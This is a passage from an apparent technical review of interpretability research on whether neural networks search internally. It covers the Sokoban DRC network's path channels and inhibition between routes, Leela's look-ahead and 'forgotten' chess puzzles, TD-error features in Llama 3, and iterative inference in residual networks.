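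*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that a network with L layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. A one-layer network, which can handle diameters up to 3, generalised less well when its training graphs had diameters of at most 2, and started to rely on a heuristic when they included diameters of 4. The training data needed to include graphs at the limit of the network's capacity but few beyond it. Brinkmann's network fits this pattern loosely, since it also uses a heuristic on paths that its main algorithm can't cover.

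### Finding paths without chaining

Some networks find paths without following edges layer by layer. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts shortest paths using distances between learned representations of the edges, and contrasts this with the iterative mechanism that Brinkmann and colleagues found. A network with a good enough measure of distance could move to whichever neighbour is closest to the goal. It would estimate how good each candidate is without representing the rest of the route.

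When the graph stays the same, a network may also rely on memory instead of search. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) examined a five-layer transformer trained on parts of a fixed larger graph. The network learned the whole graph first and only gradually adapted to the part it was given. It had trained on shortest paths of three to five edges but could produce valid paths of more than ten, which suggests that it follows likely routes instead of the shortest ones. Long correct paths are therefore poor evidence of search unless the graph is new to the network.

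### What determines the direction

Branching has the clearest influence on the direction of planning. A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms, with the goal at the end of one arm. Working back from the goal is trivial because each node has only one predecessor. Working forward, the network has to choose one of d arms before it reaches the goal, and a guess is right 1/d of the time. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that a network given such a graph in its prompt completely failed to generate the forward path.

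Branching can make one direction harder to learn, but not impossible. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network to give only the first step on star-shaped graphs, and it did reasonably well even on their balanced graphs. Their network had no causal mask, the restriction that lets each token receive information only from earlier ones, and was trained on hundreds of millions of examples.

A network can also work in one direction and write its answer in the other, as Brinkmann's does, so the order of the output is an unreliable guide to the order of the computation. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write out their intermediate steps. Going from goal to root is the simpler task for these transformers. Going from root to goal takes two stages, because the network first has to find the path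 by working back from the goal.

Architecture determines how far information can travel in one operation. In DRC(3,3) it moves one square per convolution, so starting from both ends saves a lot of time. Attention can connect any two tokens, so one layer can join long segments, although a causal mask limits this. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) predicts that a three-layer transformer with a mask can chain four facts only if they appear in a favourable order, for example with the third fact after the second and fourth, so that its token can receive information from both. In the experiment, accuracy was perfect for three steps, 46.1 per cent for four and 25.1 per cent for five.

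The input also has to show the goal for a network to plan backward from it. Sokoban shows the targets from the first move. The task in *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) gives a starting point and a number of steps, and the network has to find where they lead, so there is no goal to work back from. A chess position doesn't show which checkmate to aim for either. Leela's head L12H12 carries information from later moves to earlier ones, but this doesn't show that the network found the later move first.

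Both restrictions affect the register tokens in Brinkmann's network. These tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from receiving it, and they have to start climbing from other nodes. Putting the goal before the list of edges would be a simple test of how much its visibility matters. If the register tokens still started from other nodes, the goal's position in the prompt could not be the whole explanation.

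## Value estimates attached to the alternatives

Search also requires a value estimate for each candidate route, because a network could build several routes, from either end, without rating them. Each estimate must respond to the route's consequences and affect whether the network chooses that route. The estimates must share a scale so that the network can compare them.

A value head rates only the current position, so it does not meet this description. In the two-move game, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, a perfect value head outputs 3 and would still output 3 if B were worth −50.

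The policy head gives each move a logit, but only the differences between logits affect the choice. If there are two moves, A and B, logits of 3 and 1 give A a probability of 88 per cent, and so do logits of 13 and 11. A logit may also be high because the move is common in similar positions, regardless of what it leads to.

The probability that the network will play a move is harder to separate from the move's value, because a strong network usually plays the moves it should rate highly. The two differ when a player has no good options. For example, a chess player with only one legal move is certain to play it, even if it loses.

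### Telling value from confidence

Suppose a researcher finds one activation associated with A and another associated with B. Two changes to the game would help determine whether these activations represent values or confidence. The table assumes a player who turns values into probabilities with a softmax.

| Change to the game | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of playing A | Chance of playing B |
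|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Every outcome is 10 higher | 13 | 11 | 88% | 12% |
| A becomes illegal | – | 1 | 0% | 100% |

If the activations represent values, both should rise in the second row, and B's should stay the same in the third. If they represent confidence, both should stay the same in the second row, and B's should change in the third. The second row is decisive only if the activations rise, because a network might store only that A is 2 better than B. That difference is enough to choose between them, and it doesn't change when every outcome improves equally.

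These tests show what the activations track. The researcher would still have to raise B's activation above A's and check that the player switches.

### Activation strength as value

The best candidate for an internal value is the activation strength in DRC(3,3)'s path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to an action-value function, Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Here the square corresponds to the state and the direction of the push corresponds to the action.

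The positive activation comes partly from the targets, and the extension kernels carry it back towards the boxes. Obstacles contribute negative activation. Where two routes for a box diverge, the direction with the stronger activation survives. Other parts of the network can therefore favour or penalise a route by adding or subtracting activation.

Conventional search programs often use separate quantities to decide which branch to explore next and which finished plan to carry out. The A* algorithm, for example, explores branches in order of the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and judges finished plans by their actual length. In DRC(3,3), the same activation seems to determine both how far a route grows and whether the network chooses it over competing routes.

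### How the network abandons a dead end

The extension kernels pass on negative activation the same way as positive activation, so the kernel that builds a route backward from its goal can also spread negative activation backward from an obstacle.

For example, a corridor of three squares might lead from a junction at square 1 to a wall just beyond square 3. The network has already built a route down the corridor, with an activation of 1 on each square, and the wall stays at −1. In a simplified kernel, each square's new value is the average of its old value and the next square's old value.

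| Round | Square 1 (junction) | Square 2 | Square 3 (next to the wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.875 |

If another direction at the junction has a steady activation of 0.5, it overtakes the corridor in round 4. No part of the network has to explicitly label the corridor a dead end. If a researcher changes the wall's −1 to 1, every square stays at 1, so the corridor's activation stays above 0.5 and the route continues into the wall.

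Taufeeque and colleagues observed much the same sequence in the real network, on a large level where the first route fails. A box at a point they call D1 could go right, but the network first builds a route that leads elsewhere and hits walls near another point, D3. Negative activation from those walls travels back along the route and removes it, which lets the "right" channel become active at D1. The new route then grows until it meets the chain coming back from the target.

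To test this explanation, they forced the activations on the wall squares near D3 to be positive. The network then stopped backing out of the dead end and tried to join the two chains through the wall.

They repeated the intervention on a larger set of 512 levels. They looked for moments when the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in a single step, just after the activation on a neighbouring square had turned negative. They then made the neighbour's activation positive and counted a success if the planned square kept its activation. This worked in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels, with a margin of error of 5 points, but in only 48.9 per cent for the short-term channels.

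Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activation there also takes part in the competition between directions and helps the network avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. They expect that filtering out those cases would raise the figure, which is plausible but untested. The experiment began with squares that had a negative neighbour, so it does not measure how often the network abandons routes for other reasons.

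There are probably other reasons. In one of the levels that Bush and colleagues built for their own DRC network, the decoded plan at first has the agent push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The corridor is open, but the box would block it, and the agent could then not get to the left of the box to push it right, or reach another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

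A wall at the end of the box's path can't explain this change, because the problem is the agent's access, which the extension kernels do not track. The example is still good evidence that plans respond to quite indirect consequences. But the probes' output for each square is only an arrow or no arrow, so it can't show whether the first route gradually lost value or the network just replaced it.

### Taking the longer path

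An action-value function should separate open routes from blocked ones and also rank the open ones. Under the training rewards, solving a level with one box earns 11 minus 0.1 for every step, ignoring any discount on later rewards. If the agent needs one step per square, a route of 7 squares is worth 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 and a route of 13 squares is worth 11 − 1.3 = 9.7, so the first push of the shorter route should have the higher value.

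DRC(3,3) usually chooses the shorter path, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does so without representing length in the path channels. Paths grow one square at a time from both ends, so a short path usually connects first. Once a path connects, its activation becomes stronger and suppresses that of the other paths.

If so, giving the longer path a head start should make the network choose it. The researchers tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. Before the first move, they wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's hidden state. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which had the stronger activation when it reached the target. They attribute that advantage to the kernels that extend paths in a straight line. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter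 one.

Without the second result, a bias towards the longer route's direction could explain the first. Together, the results suggest that the network prefers the route nearest to completion and does not count the squares already in the plan. In that respect it is closer to greedy best-first search than to A*, since greedy best-first search ranks options only by the estimated distance still to go. However, the evidence comes from one level and from a hidden state that the network did not produce on its own.

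Taufeeque and colleagues go too far in saying that the path channels do not capture length at all. On very large boards, activation fades along paths, which resembles a discount on distant rewards, although they attribute the fading to kernels that only had to work on small boards. The fading evidently did not stop the 13-square route from winning.

Another set of examples is harder to explain as a race to connect. Bush and colleagues report that their agent also plans successfully in levels where a wall disappears partway through and opens a better route. If the first route to connect always won, the agent should stick with the old route. These examples come from a different network and show decoded plans instead of activation strengths, so they don't refute the explanation, but they suggest that a plan can be replaced even after it is complete.

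There are further differences from a textbook action-value function:

- Q(s, a) depends on the whole state, including every box and the agent. The path channels treat each box's route separately, and each layer has its own version of the values.
- In a textbook search, value passes back from outcomes to the actions that lead to them. In DRC(3,3), it also passes forward, so a problem at the beginning of a route can weaken the end.
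- A search program assigns a value to a plan. Here, the value emerges as activations along the route settle, and different squares of one plan can have different strengths.

The ratings can also be erratic. Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes changes which plan wins even though the best plan stays the same.

### Whether path channels represent value or confidence

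The path channels fit much of the description of a value estimate. Their activations belong to particular routes, help determine which route the network keeps, and fall when a route runs into a wall. They must also be comparable between directions on the same square, because the competition between those directions could not work otherwise. They seem poor at rating the efficiency of routes that are all feasible.

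The activations also resemble confidence. Strong activations predict the agent's later pushes, which is one of the tests the researchers used to check what the channels represent. In the level with two equally good routes, the losing route's activation has collapsed by the end of the competition, even though the route is still as good as the winner. By then, the activations reflect the network's choice more than the merits of the options.

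The value interpretation is therefore most convincing before the competition ends. A Sokoban version of the illegal-move test could check it. A researcher would first cut the connections through which the two routes inhibit each other, because otherwise blocking one route would strengthen the other simply by removing its rival. The researcher would then wall off the leading route. The remaining route's activation should stay about the same if activation strength represents value, and increase if it represents confidence.

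Editing the channels also changes what the agent does, so activation strength may be best understood as support for a route, which combines the route's estimated value with the agent's commitment to it.

### Chess and Go

In familiar chess and Go programs, the search program around the network assigns values to individual moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, runs its network on positions that could follow each move and passes the resulting values back to that move. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, applies a learned evaluation at the end of each line it examines. In both cases, hand-written code compares the moves, so the network only has to rate one position at a time.

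Inside the networks, the evidence is much weaker. The experiments on Leela by Jenner, Cruz, Sandmann, Lin and their colleagues provide no causal evidence of a separate value for each move. They changed representations of future moves or of the pieces' control of squares, and measured the effect on move probabilities. If disrupting the representation of a checkmate on h4 makes a knight move less likely, the disruption may have first lowered an internal rating of the knight move, or it may have removed a feature that directly raises the move's probability. The measured change would be the same in both cases.

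For Go, there is no comparable result to set against the Sokoban findings, and whether Go networks rate moves internally remains an open question.

Leela would be a practical place to look. To get a target value for each legal move in a position, a researcher could play the move, run the value head on the result, and reverse the sign because it is then the opponent's turn. The researcher could then probe the activations for the original position for those values, and use steering to raise or lower one of them. Positions where every legal move loses would be most useful, because the network may still be confident about one move but should not rate any of them highly.

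### Learned values in a language model

Evidence of value-like quantities also comes from a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, learns from rewards described in its prompt. They looked for signs of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which keeps an estimate Q of each action's value and corrects it after every step:

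δ = r + γ max Q(next state) − Q(current state, action)

Q(current state, action) ← Q(current state, action) + αδ

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. The error δ measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the estimate. Suppose an agent values "left" at 2. It goes left, gets no reward, and arrives in a state where the best action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. With α = 0.2, the value of "left" rises to 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5.

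In the main task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again to earn a reward. It played 30 rounds, the first seven with random moves. A Q-learning model fitted its choices better than one based only on immediate rewards.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few active features. Some features correlated with Q-values and others with TD errors. The feature that correlated most strongly with the TD error, at 0.58, was in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks. Setting it to zero before each choice made Llama significantly worse at the task. Removing the feature that had the lowest correlation in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. Holding the TD feature at −10 also weakened the correlations with Q-values in later blocks.

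This is causal evidence that Llama uses something like a TD error when it learns from rewards. It is less direct evidence that Llama attaches values to options, because Demircan and colleagues intervened on the error signal. They did not raise the value of "left" alone and check whether Llama then chose it. A correlation of 0.58 also leaves much of the feature's activity unexplained.

Confidence is also a possible confound in their second task, where Llama had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5×5 grid. Removing four features that correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or more made its predictions significantly worse, while removing control features had very little effect. But these agents tend to play the moves they value most, so a feature that tracks their Q-values may also track Llama's confidence in its next prediction. Llama did predict the same moves less well when the prompt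 gave random rewards, so it was not just memorising action sequences.

In a third task, Llama predicted the next stop on a random walk through a graph. This task had no rewards, but similar error signals still appeared. A TD error can correct predictions about where a walk will go as well as estimates of reward, so finding one is not enough to show that a model assigns values to its options.

Even strong evidence that Llama represents Q-values would not be evidence of search. Q-learning stores the results of past experience, so an agent can compare two actions without working out where either leads. To distinguish search from the use of stored values, a researcher could let Llama learn the task and then state in the prompt that left and right now lead to the opposite states. A model that works out consequences should change its first choice immediately, while one that relies on stored values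 would have to try the actions again first.

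## How one alternative is selected

A network may represent several candidates and rate each one without comparing the ratings internally. Selection requires the candidates to interact. If a researcher raises the network's rating of candidate B, its support for candidate A should fall, even though nothing about A has changed.

Every policy network shows this pattern at its output, whether or not anything inside it compares moves. The last step is a softmax, which divides a total probability of 1 among the legal moves:

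p(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + …)

Here z_A is the logit of move A. Lowering z_B shrinks the denominator, which raises p(A).

### Competition that the softmax creates

Suppose three separate parts of a network score moves A, B and C, with no connections between them. The table uses invented logits.

| Situation | Logits of A, B, C | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of A ÷ chance of C |
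|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2, 2, 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 2.7 |
| B weakened, separate scorers | 2, 0, 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 2.7 |
| B weakened, and A released from inhibition by B | 3, 0, 1 | 84% | 4% | 11% | 7.4 |

In the second row, A's probability rises by 25 percentage points, although the part that scores A does exactly what it did before. A researcher who measured only A's probability might conclude that the two moves compete inside the network.

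The last column distinguishes the two cases. The ratio p(A)/p(C) equals exp(z_A − z_C), which doesn't include B's score, so weakening B leaves the ratio unchanged if the alternatives are scored separately. If B was suppressing A inside the network, weakening B should increase the ratio.

In chess positions with two good lines, Cruz found that disrupting one line favours the other, but the log odds he measured would rise even if the lines never interacted. A better test would compare the probability of the favoured move with those of unrelated third moves. It wouldn't be conclusive, because activations copied from a different board might also help the favoured move directly, but a constant ratio between these probabilities would be a strong sign that the softmax alone caused the rise.

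Attention head L12H12 doesn't supply the missing comparison either. The weights with which one square attends to the others add up to 1, so a larger weight on one leaves less for the rest. But the two first moves land on different squares, each with its own set of weights, and the head mostly carries information about each line's follow-up to the square of that line's first move. Weakening one of these links therefore doesn't make more attention available for the other.

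### Inhibition between routes in Sokoban

In DRC(3,3), the competition takes place well before the output. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a winner-takes-all mechanism. It operates among the short-term path channels for boxes, which represent pushes due within about ten steps. On each square, the kernels between these channels add a channel's activation to itself and subtract it from the channels for other directions. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a push due now does not suppress one planned for later.

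Part of the inhibition works through a gate. A ConvLSTM layer computes new content for its memory as a product i × j, where j is a sigmoid, a function whose output lies between 0 and 1. For example, an input of 2 gives j a value of 0.88, and an input of −3 gives it 0.05. When j is close to 0, the product is also close to 0, however large i is. Taufeeque and colleagues traced a case in which an active short-term "right" channel sends a strong negative signal to the j gate of a short-term "down" channel. The "down" channel then stays inactive even while a long-term channel keeps sending it a signal.

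A simplified example shows how a small lead can determine which move is selected. Suppose a box can go down first or right first, and on the box's square the "down" channel starts at 0.52 and the "right" channel at 0.48. In each round, a channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus 0.5 times the other channel's old value, and values can't go below 0 or above 1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

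| Round | Down | Right | Down, inhibition cut | Right, inhibition cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the two channels doubles every round until one reaches its maximum and the other is inactive. A softmax applied to the starting values would give 51 and 49 per cent and leave both activations unchanged. Without inhibition between them, both channels grow to the maximum, and the network has two complete routes for one box.

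The real network behaves much like this on the level with two equally good routes. The slightly stronger direction increases its lead, and the choice is settled about four ticks after both routes appear. The network chooses "down", at least partly because the channels for "down" reinforce themselves more strongly than those for "right" do. Either choice is fine here, but the same bias could presumably also decide between routes that are only nearly equal.

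To test the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. The route that goes right and then down, which normally disappears, stayed active alongside the selected route. This is what the inhibition account predicts, and it's hard to attribute to general damage because the other route remained a coherent path. It is also direct evidence that these kernels, rather than the softmax at the output, eliminate the other route.

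However, the demonstration covers one specially built level and one pair of directions. Cutting the same kernels on a large set of ordinary levels would show how often the network needs them and whether it solves fewer levels when rival routes stay active.

The network can replace its first choice of route when the activations that act as value estimates change. On the large level with a dead end, "down" first beats "right" at the junction because the straight kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, but it loses once the negative activation from the wall arrives.

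### When the inhibition appears in training

Training produces the inhibition early. Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of the network and measured the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves (self) and to the other directions (cross). They combined the two as

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure moved from −1 to +1 within about the first 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the 2 billion total. They describe the change as a rapid phase transition.

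The formula may make the change look sharper than it was. It equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same score as weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The result therefore shows when the weights reached the right signs, but not when the competition became strong enough to matter. Both weights kept growing in magnitude for the rest of training, reaching about 0.5 for self and −0.2 for cross.

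The four other networks have broadly the same pattern, though Taufeeque and colleagues describe some connections between directions as weaker rather than negative. A weak positive connection can't inhibit anything, so the competition may be less complete in some of these networks.

### From the winning route to the next move

The competition determines which way a box should leave its square, but the agent still has to get behind the box and push it. The agent-movement channels combine the pushes copied from the boxes' routes with paths from the agent to the boxes. This produces a complete route for the agent, although the network needs only the first move.

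Four "grid next action" channels, one for each direction, extract that move. The network shifts the agent and box channels relative to each other and subtracts one from the other, which leaves activation on the agent's square. Another channel detects the agent at the first tick and strengthens the signal there. The agent-movement channels for each direction also subtract from the next-action channels for the other three, so the directions compete a second time. By the second tick, the channel for the next move is strongly active on the agent's square.

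Pooling then spreads this peak across the board into four "pooled next action" channels. At the last tick, the channel for the chosen direction is active on every square, and a final MLP with 256 hidden units computes the action from it. This explains why forcing the pooled channels almost always changes the action. The direction has already been selected by the time the signal reaches these channels, so the softmax has little effect on the choice.

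Taufeeque and colleagues say their account doesn't cover how or when the network switches between boxes. The inhibition they found selects between directions on one square. The agent sometimes pushes one box a few squares, moves a second box, and returns to the first, which saves steps. The order in which it moves the boxes can also determine whether a level is solvable.

### Right moves that lead in the middle layers and lose at the output

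Leela sometimes ranks one move first in its middle layers but plays another. Sandmann and colleagues used their adapted logit lens to find puzzles they call "forgotten", where the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 failed puzzles, all of them forgotten. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes.

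In one chess position, Black should sacrifice the queen by capturing on b1 with check. This move has a probability of 57 per cent after the second-to-last layer, compared with 9 per cent for a quiet pawn move to b5. In the final output, both moves have about 36 per cent, with the pawn move very slightly ahead.

The pattern is similar across the forgotten puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them. The right move gives check in 76.9 per cent and is a capture in 77.9 per cent, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which need very little calculation.

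In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention sublayer, so the last MLP must be what displaces it. One layer earlier, the right move ranks first in only 3,781 of 8,648 puzzles (44 per cent), by Sandmann and colleagues' counts, so the last attention sublayer appears to help the right move on balance.

An MLP processes each square separately, so the last MLP can raise or lower the activations on a square using information already there, but it can't make a new comparison between moves that land on different squares. This looks more like a late adjustment to several separate scores than like the inhibition in Sokoban, although earlier attention steps may have brought information about rival moves to each square.

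### Whether look-ahead produced the lost solution

Look-ahead still seems to work in these puzzles, since patching, ablation and probes give much the same results as in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square did more damage than 95 per cent of patches on random squares, and found it in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

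A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right move ranks first at even one intermediate layer, but that ranking doesn't show that the network found the move by look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and most of the solutions are captures, so some could have ranked first just because they were captures.

To check this, Sandmann and colleagues cut the attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's target to the first, and read the policy after the second-to-last layer. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at that point.

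| What they cut | Puzzles where the right move lost first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The most active other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

In a large minority of these puzzles, the right move was leading because of look-ahead. The authors treat the figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes, and the figures did rise when they cut a second head. For more than half of the puzzles, though, the experiment doesn't show whether look-ahead was necessary. There is good evidence that the network computed the solution and then discarded it in some of the forgotten puzzles, but weaker evidence that it did so in all 8,648.

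### What the value head and the training target add

Sandmann and colleagues played the right move and Leela's chosen move on the board separately, and ran the network again after each. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move. These two evaluations weren't available to the network when it chose its move, so the figure doesn't show that it had already identified the better one.

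In most forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position as winning only after the right move has been played, which is too late to help select it. Its mean estimate of the player's winning chance is 21.6 per cent before the right move and 75.6 per cent after it. In solved puzzles, the mean estimate before the move is 63.0 per cent.

The low figure makes sense if the value head predicts results under the policy's own choices. For a player who picks moves with probabilities π, the value of a position s is the average value of the positions that follow:

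V(s) = Σ π(m) × V(position after m)

The policy gives the right move a probability of 16.9 per cent on average, and the value head estimates about a 75.7 per cent chance of winning after that move, so it contributes roughly 12.8 points to the expected win rate. The other moves bring the total to 23.0 per cent, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. The two heads are therefore consistent, and the value head's estimate does not reflect a preference for the sacrifice that is missing from the policy.

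Leela's training target does not seem to explain why the network neglects sacrifices. The policy head learns to match how often Monte Carlo tree search visits each move, so the network would be right to neglect sacrifices if that search did too. When the researchers ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. In 77.5 per cent, the policy from the second-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final policy was.

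The objective would therefore have rewarded the solution if such positions had come up. Sandmann and colleagues think that these exact positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the last layer applies a preference that works well in ordinary positions to unusual ones where it doesn't. Consistent with this, the last layer helps the full engine on puzzles Leela already solves. On forgotten puzzles, the engine can still find the right move with enough search, but it needs more search with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's.

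### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the preference is for safety. They measured it with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, which score things such as the safety of the king and threats against each side's pieces. For each layer, they averaged the change in a term over all legal moves, weighted by the probability that the layer's policy gives them:

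preference = Σ π(m) × (term after m − term before m)

Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 10 and a sacrifice lowers it by 20. A layer's preference for king safety is the average of these changes, weighted by the probability it gives each move. A layer that gives each move 50 per cent has a preference of 5 − 10 = −5. If a later layer gives the quiet move 80 per cent and the sacrifice 20 per cent, its preference is 8 − 4 = 4. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

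This alone is weak evidence, because the later layers also produce much stronger chess moves. Strong moves in ordinary positions are often safe, so the shift might be a by-product of better play.

The steering experiment is a stronger test. For each term, the researchers used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to compute the direction in activation space that most increases the final policy's preference for that term. They then pushed the activations along that direction or against it. The best setting weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It used a push half as long as the average activation, applied after the second-to-last layer.

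On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but no longer solved 129 others. It also recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Random directions did much worse on the general puzzles.

In the general set, the same push recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The second figure is harder to explain as the removal of an override, because no single layer's policy could play the whole line in those puzzles. The right first move may still have ranked first at some layer, since solving a puzzle in this set means finding all the player's moves or reaching checkmate. Steering may work partly by making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles.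 In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten ones, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms work only because they mark certain types of move. Terms that better identify captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves do tend to steer better, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms work clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, works only slightly better than predicted, and only in the last layers.

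A further experiment supports the idea of a late override. Steering at layer 2 instead, towards attacking the opponent's king, led the network to recover 240 forgotten puzzles. The right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. If early steering had simply made the network better at finding attacks, more of the gain would probably have appeared earlier.

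On balance, there is good evidence that something in the last layers works against risky moves and makes Leela fail many puzzles. Calling it a preference for safety is reasonable but less precise. The researchers count avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves as safe play, so it is hard to tell a preference for safety from a simple bias against certain moves. Stockfish's terms also cover only one move ahead and may not match any concept inside Leela. The researchers haven't identified the weights that implement the preference or repeated the steering on a second network.

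### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Leela does not play the winning move in a forgotten puzzle, even though a researcher using the standard tools would find the third move's square active, the weight in L12H12 having its usual effect, and the continuation readable by a probe. From these findings, the researcher would naturally predict that Leela plays the winning move.

Look-ahead still affects the output in these puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues found that zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the right move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, but Leela would not have played the move in either case. Causal evidence that a structure supports a move is therefore not evidence that the structure chooses it. The same caution applies to candidates, since a network can represent a good line and play something else.

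Forgotten puzzles are consistent with look-ahead being one of several contributions to each move's score. On this account, look-ahead raises the score of a sacrifice, a general preference for quieter moves lowers it, and Leela picks the move with the highest total. The chess experiments haven't found where in Leela one candidate move suppresses another, as one route suppresses another in the Sokoban network.

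Finding a selection mechanism inside the network would require changing the estimate of a single losing move and seeing that move overtake the leader. The experiment on the wall squares in Sokoban comes close, because changing the evidence about one route changed which route remained. The steering experiment in Leela also changes which move wins, but it applies the same push to all 64 squares at once, which shifts the network's general preferences among moves without changing its estimate of any particular move.

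## Step-by-step revision across layers and recurrent ticks

The competition between routes in the Sokoban network takes several ticks, and at each tick the same kernels act on the previous tick's result. This is the remaining signature to examine, in which the network repeatedly applies the same kind of operation to a plan or set of options it represents, starting each step from the result of the last.

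Without the requirement of a represented plan, almost any deep network would count as doing step-by-step revision, because every layer works on the output of the layer before. Each step must also build on the one before. A network could hold the same finished plan in several layers, and a probe would find it at each depth even though the network had revised nothing. A researcher can test for this dependence by altering the plan at one step and checking whether the next step builds on the altered version. The wall experiment in Sokoban was roughly such a test. When the researchers made the activations on the wall squares positive, the network no longer abandoned a dead end.

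### Image classifiers that improve with depth

Networks can improve their answers step by step without having any plans to revise. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied residual networks that sort small photographs into classes. Each block of such a network adds its output to the running total:

h_(i+1) = h_i + F_i(h_i)

Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the block's output is small, then approximately

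L(h_i + F_i(h_i)) ≈ L(h_i) + F_i(h_i) · ∂L/∂h_i

Training therefore pushes each block towards outputs that make the last term negative. For example, if raising one activation by 1 would raise the loss by about 2, a block that lowers this activation by 0.1 reduces the loss by about 0.2. A stack of such blocks reduces the loss in small steps.

In the trained networks, block outputs did point against the gradient on average, most clearly in the later blocks, which also changed the activations least. When the researchers attached the final classifier after successive blocks, accuracy rose very gradually. The gains in later blocks came largely from borderline images, whose classification would flip if the probability changed by less than 10 percentage points.

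Residual training tends to produce predictions that improve with depth whether or not the network searches, so this improvement is very weak evidence of search. Leela and the language models discussed earlier are also residual networks.

Jastrzębski and colleagues add that an iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time, whereas separate blocks can apply different ones. They tested this by running the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, a gain of roughly five images out of about 51, but the loss on the test set got worse.

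They also trained networks in which many of the later blocks share one set of weights. Simple sharing worked badly. Once each repetition had its own normalisation settings, the shared 110-layer network had an error rate of 6.62 per cent, against 6.99 per cent for an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters and 6.13 per cent for the unshared original, which has three times as many. Applying one operation repeatedly can evidently come close to the accuracy of many separate ones. The network does this without representing any future actions, so even true repetition is not enough for search.

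### The Sokoban plan from tick to tick

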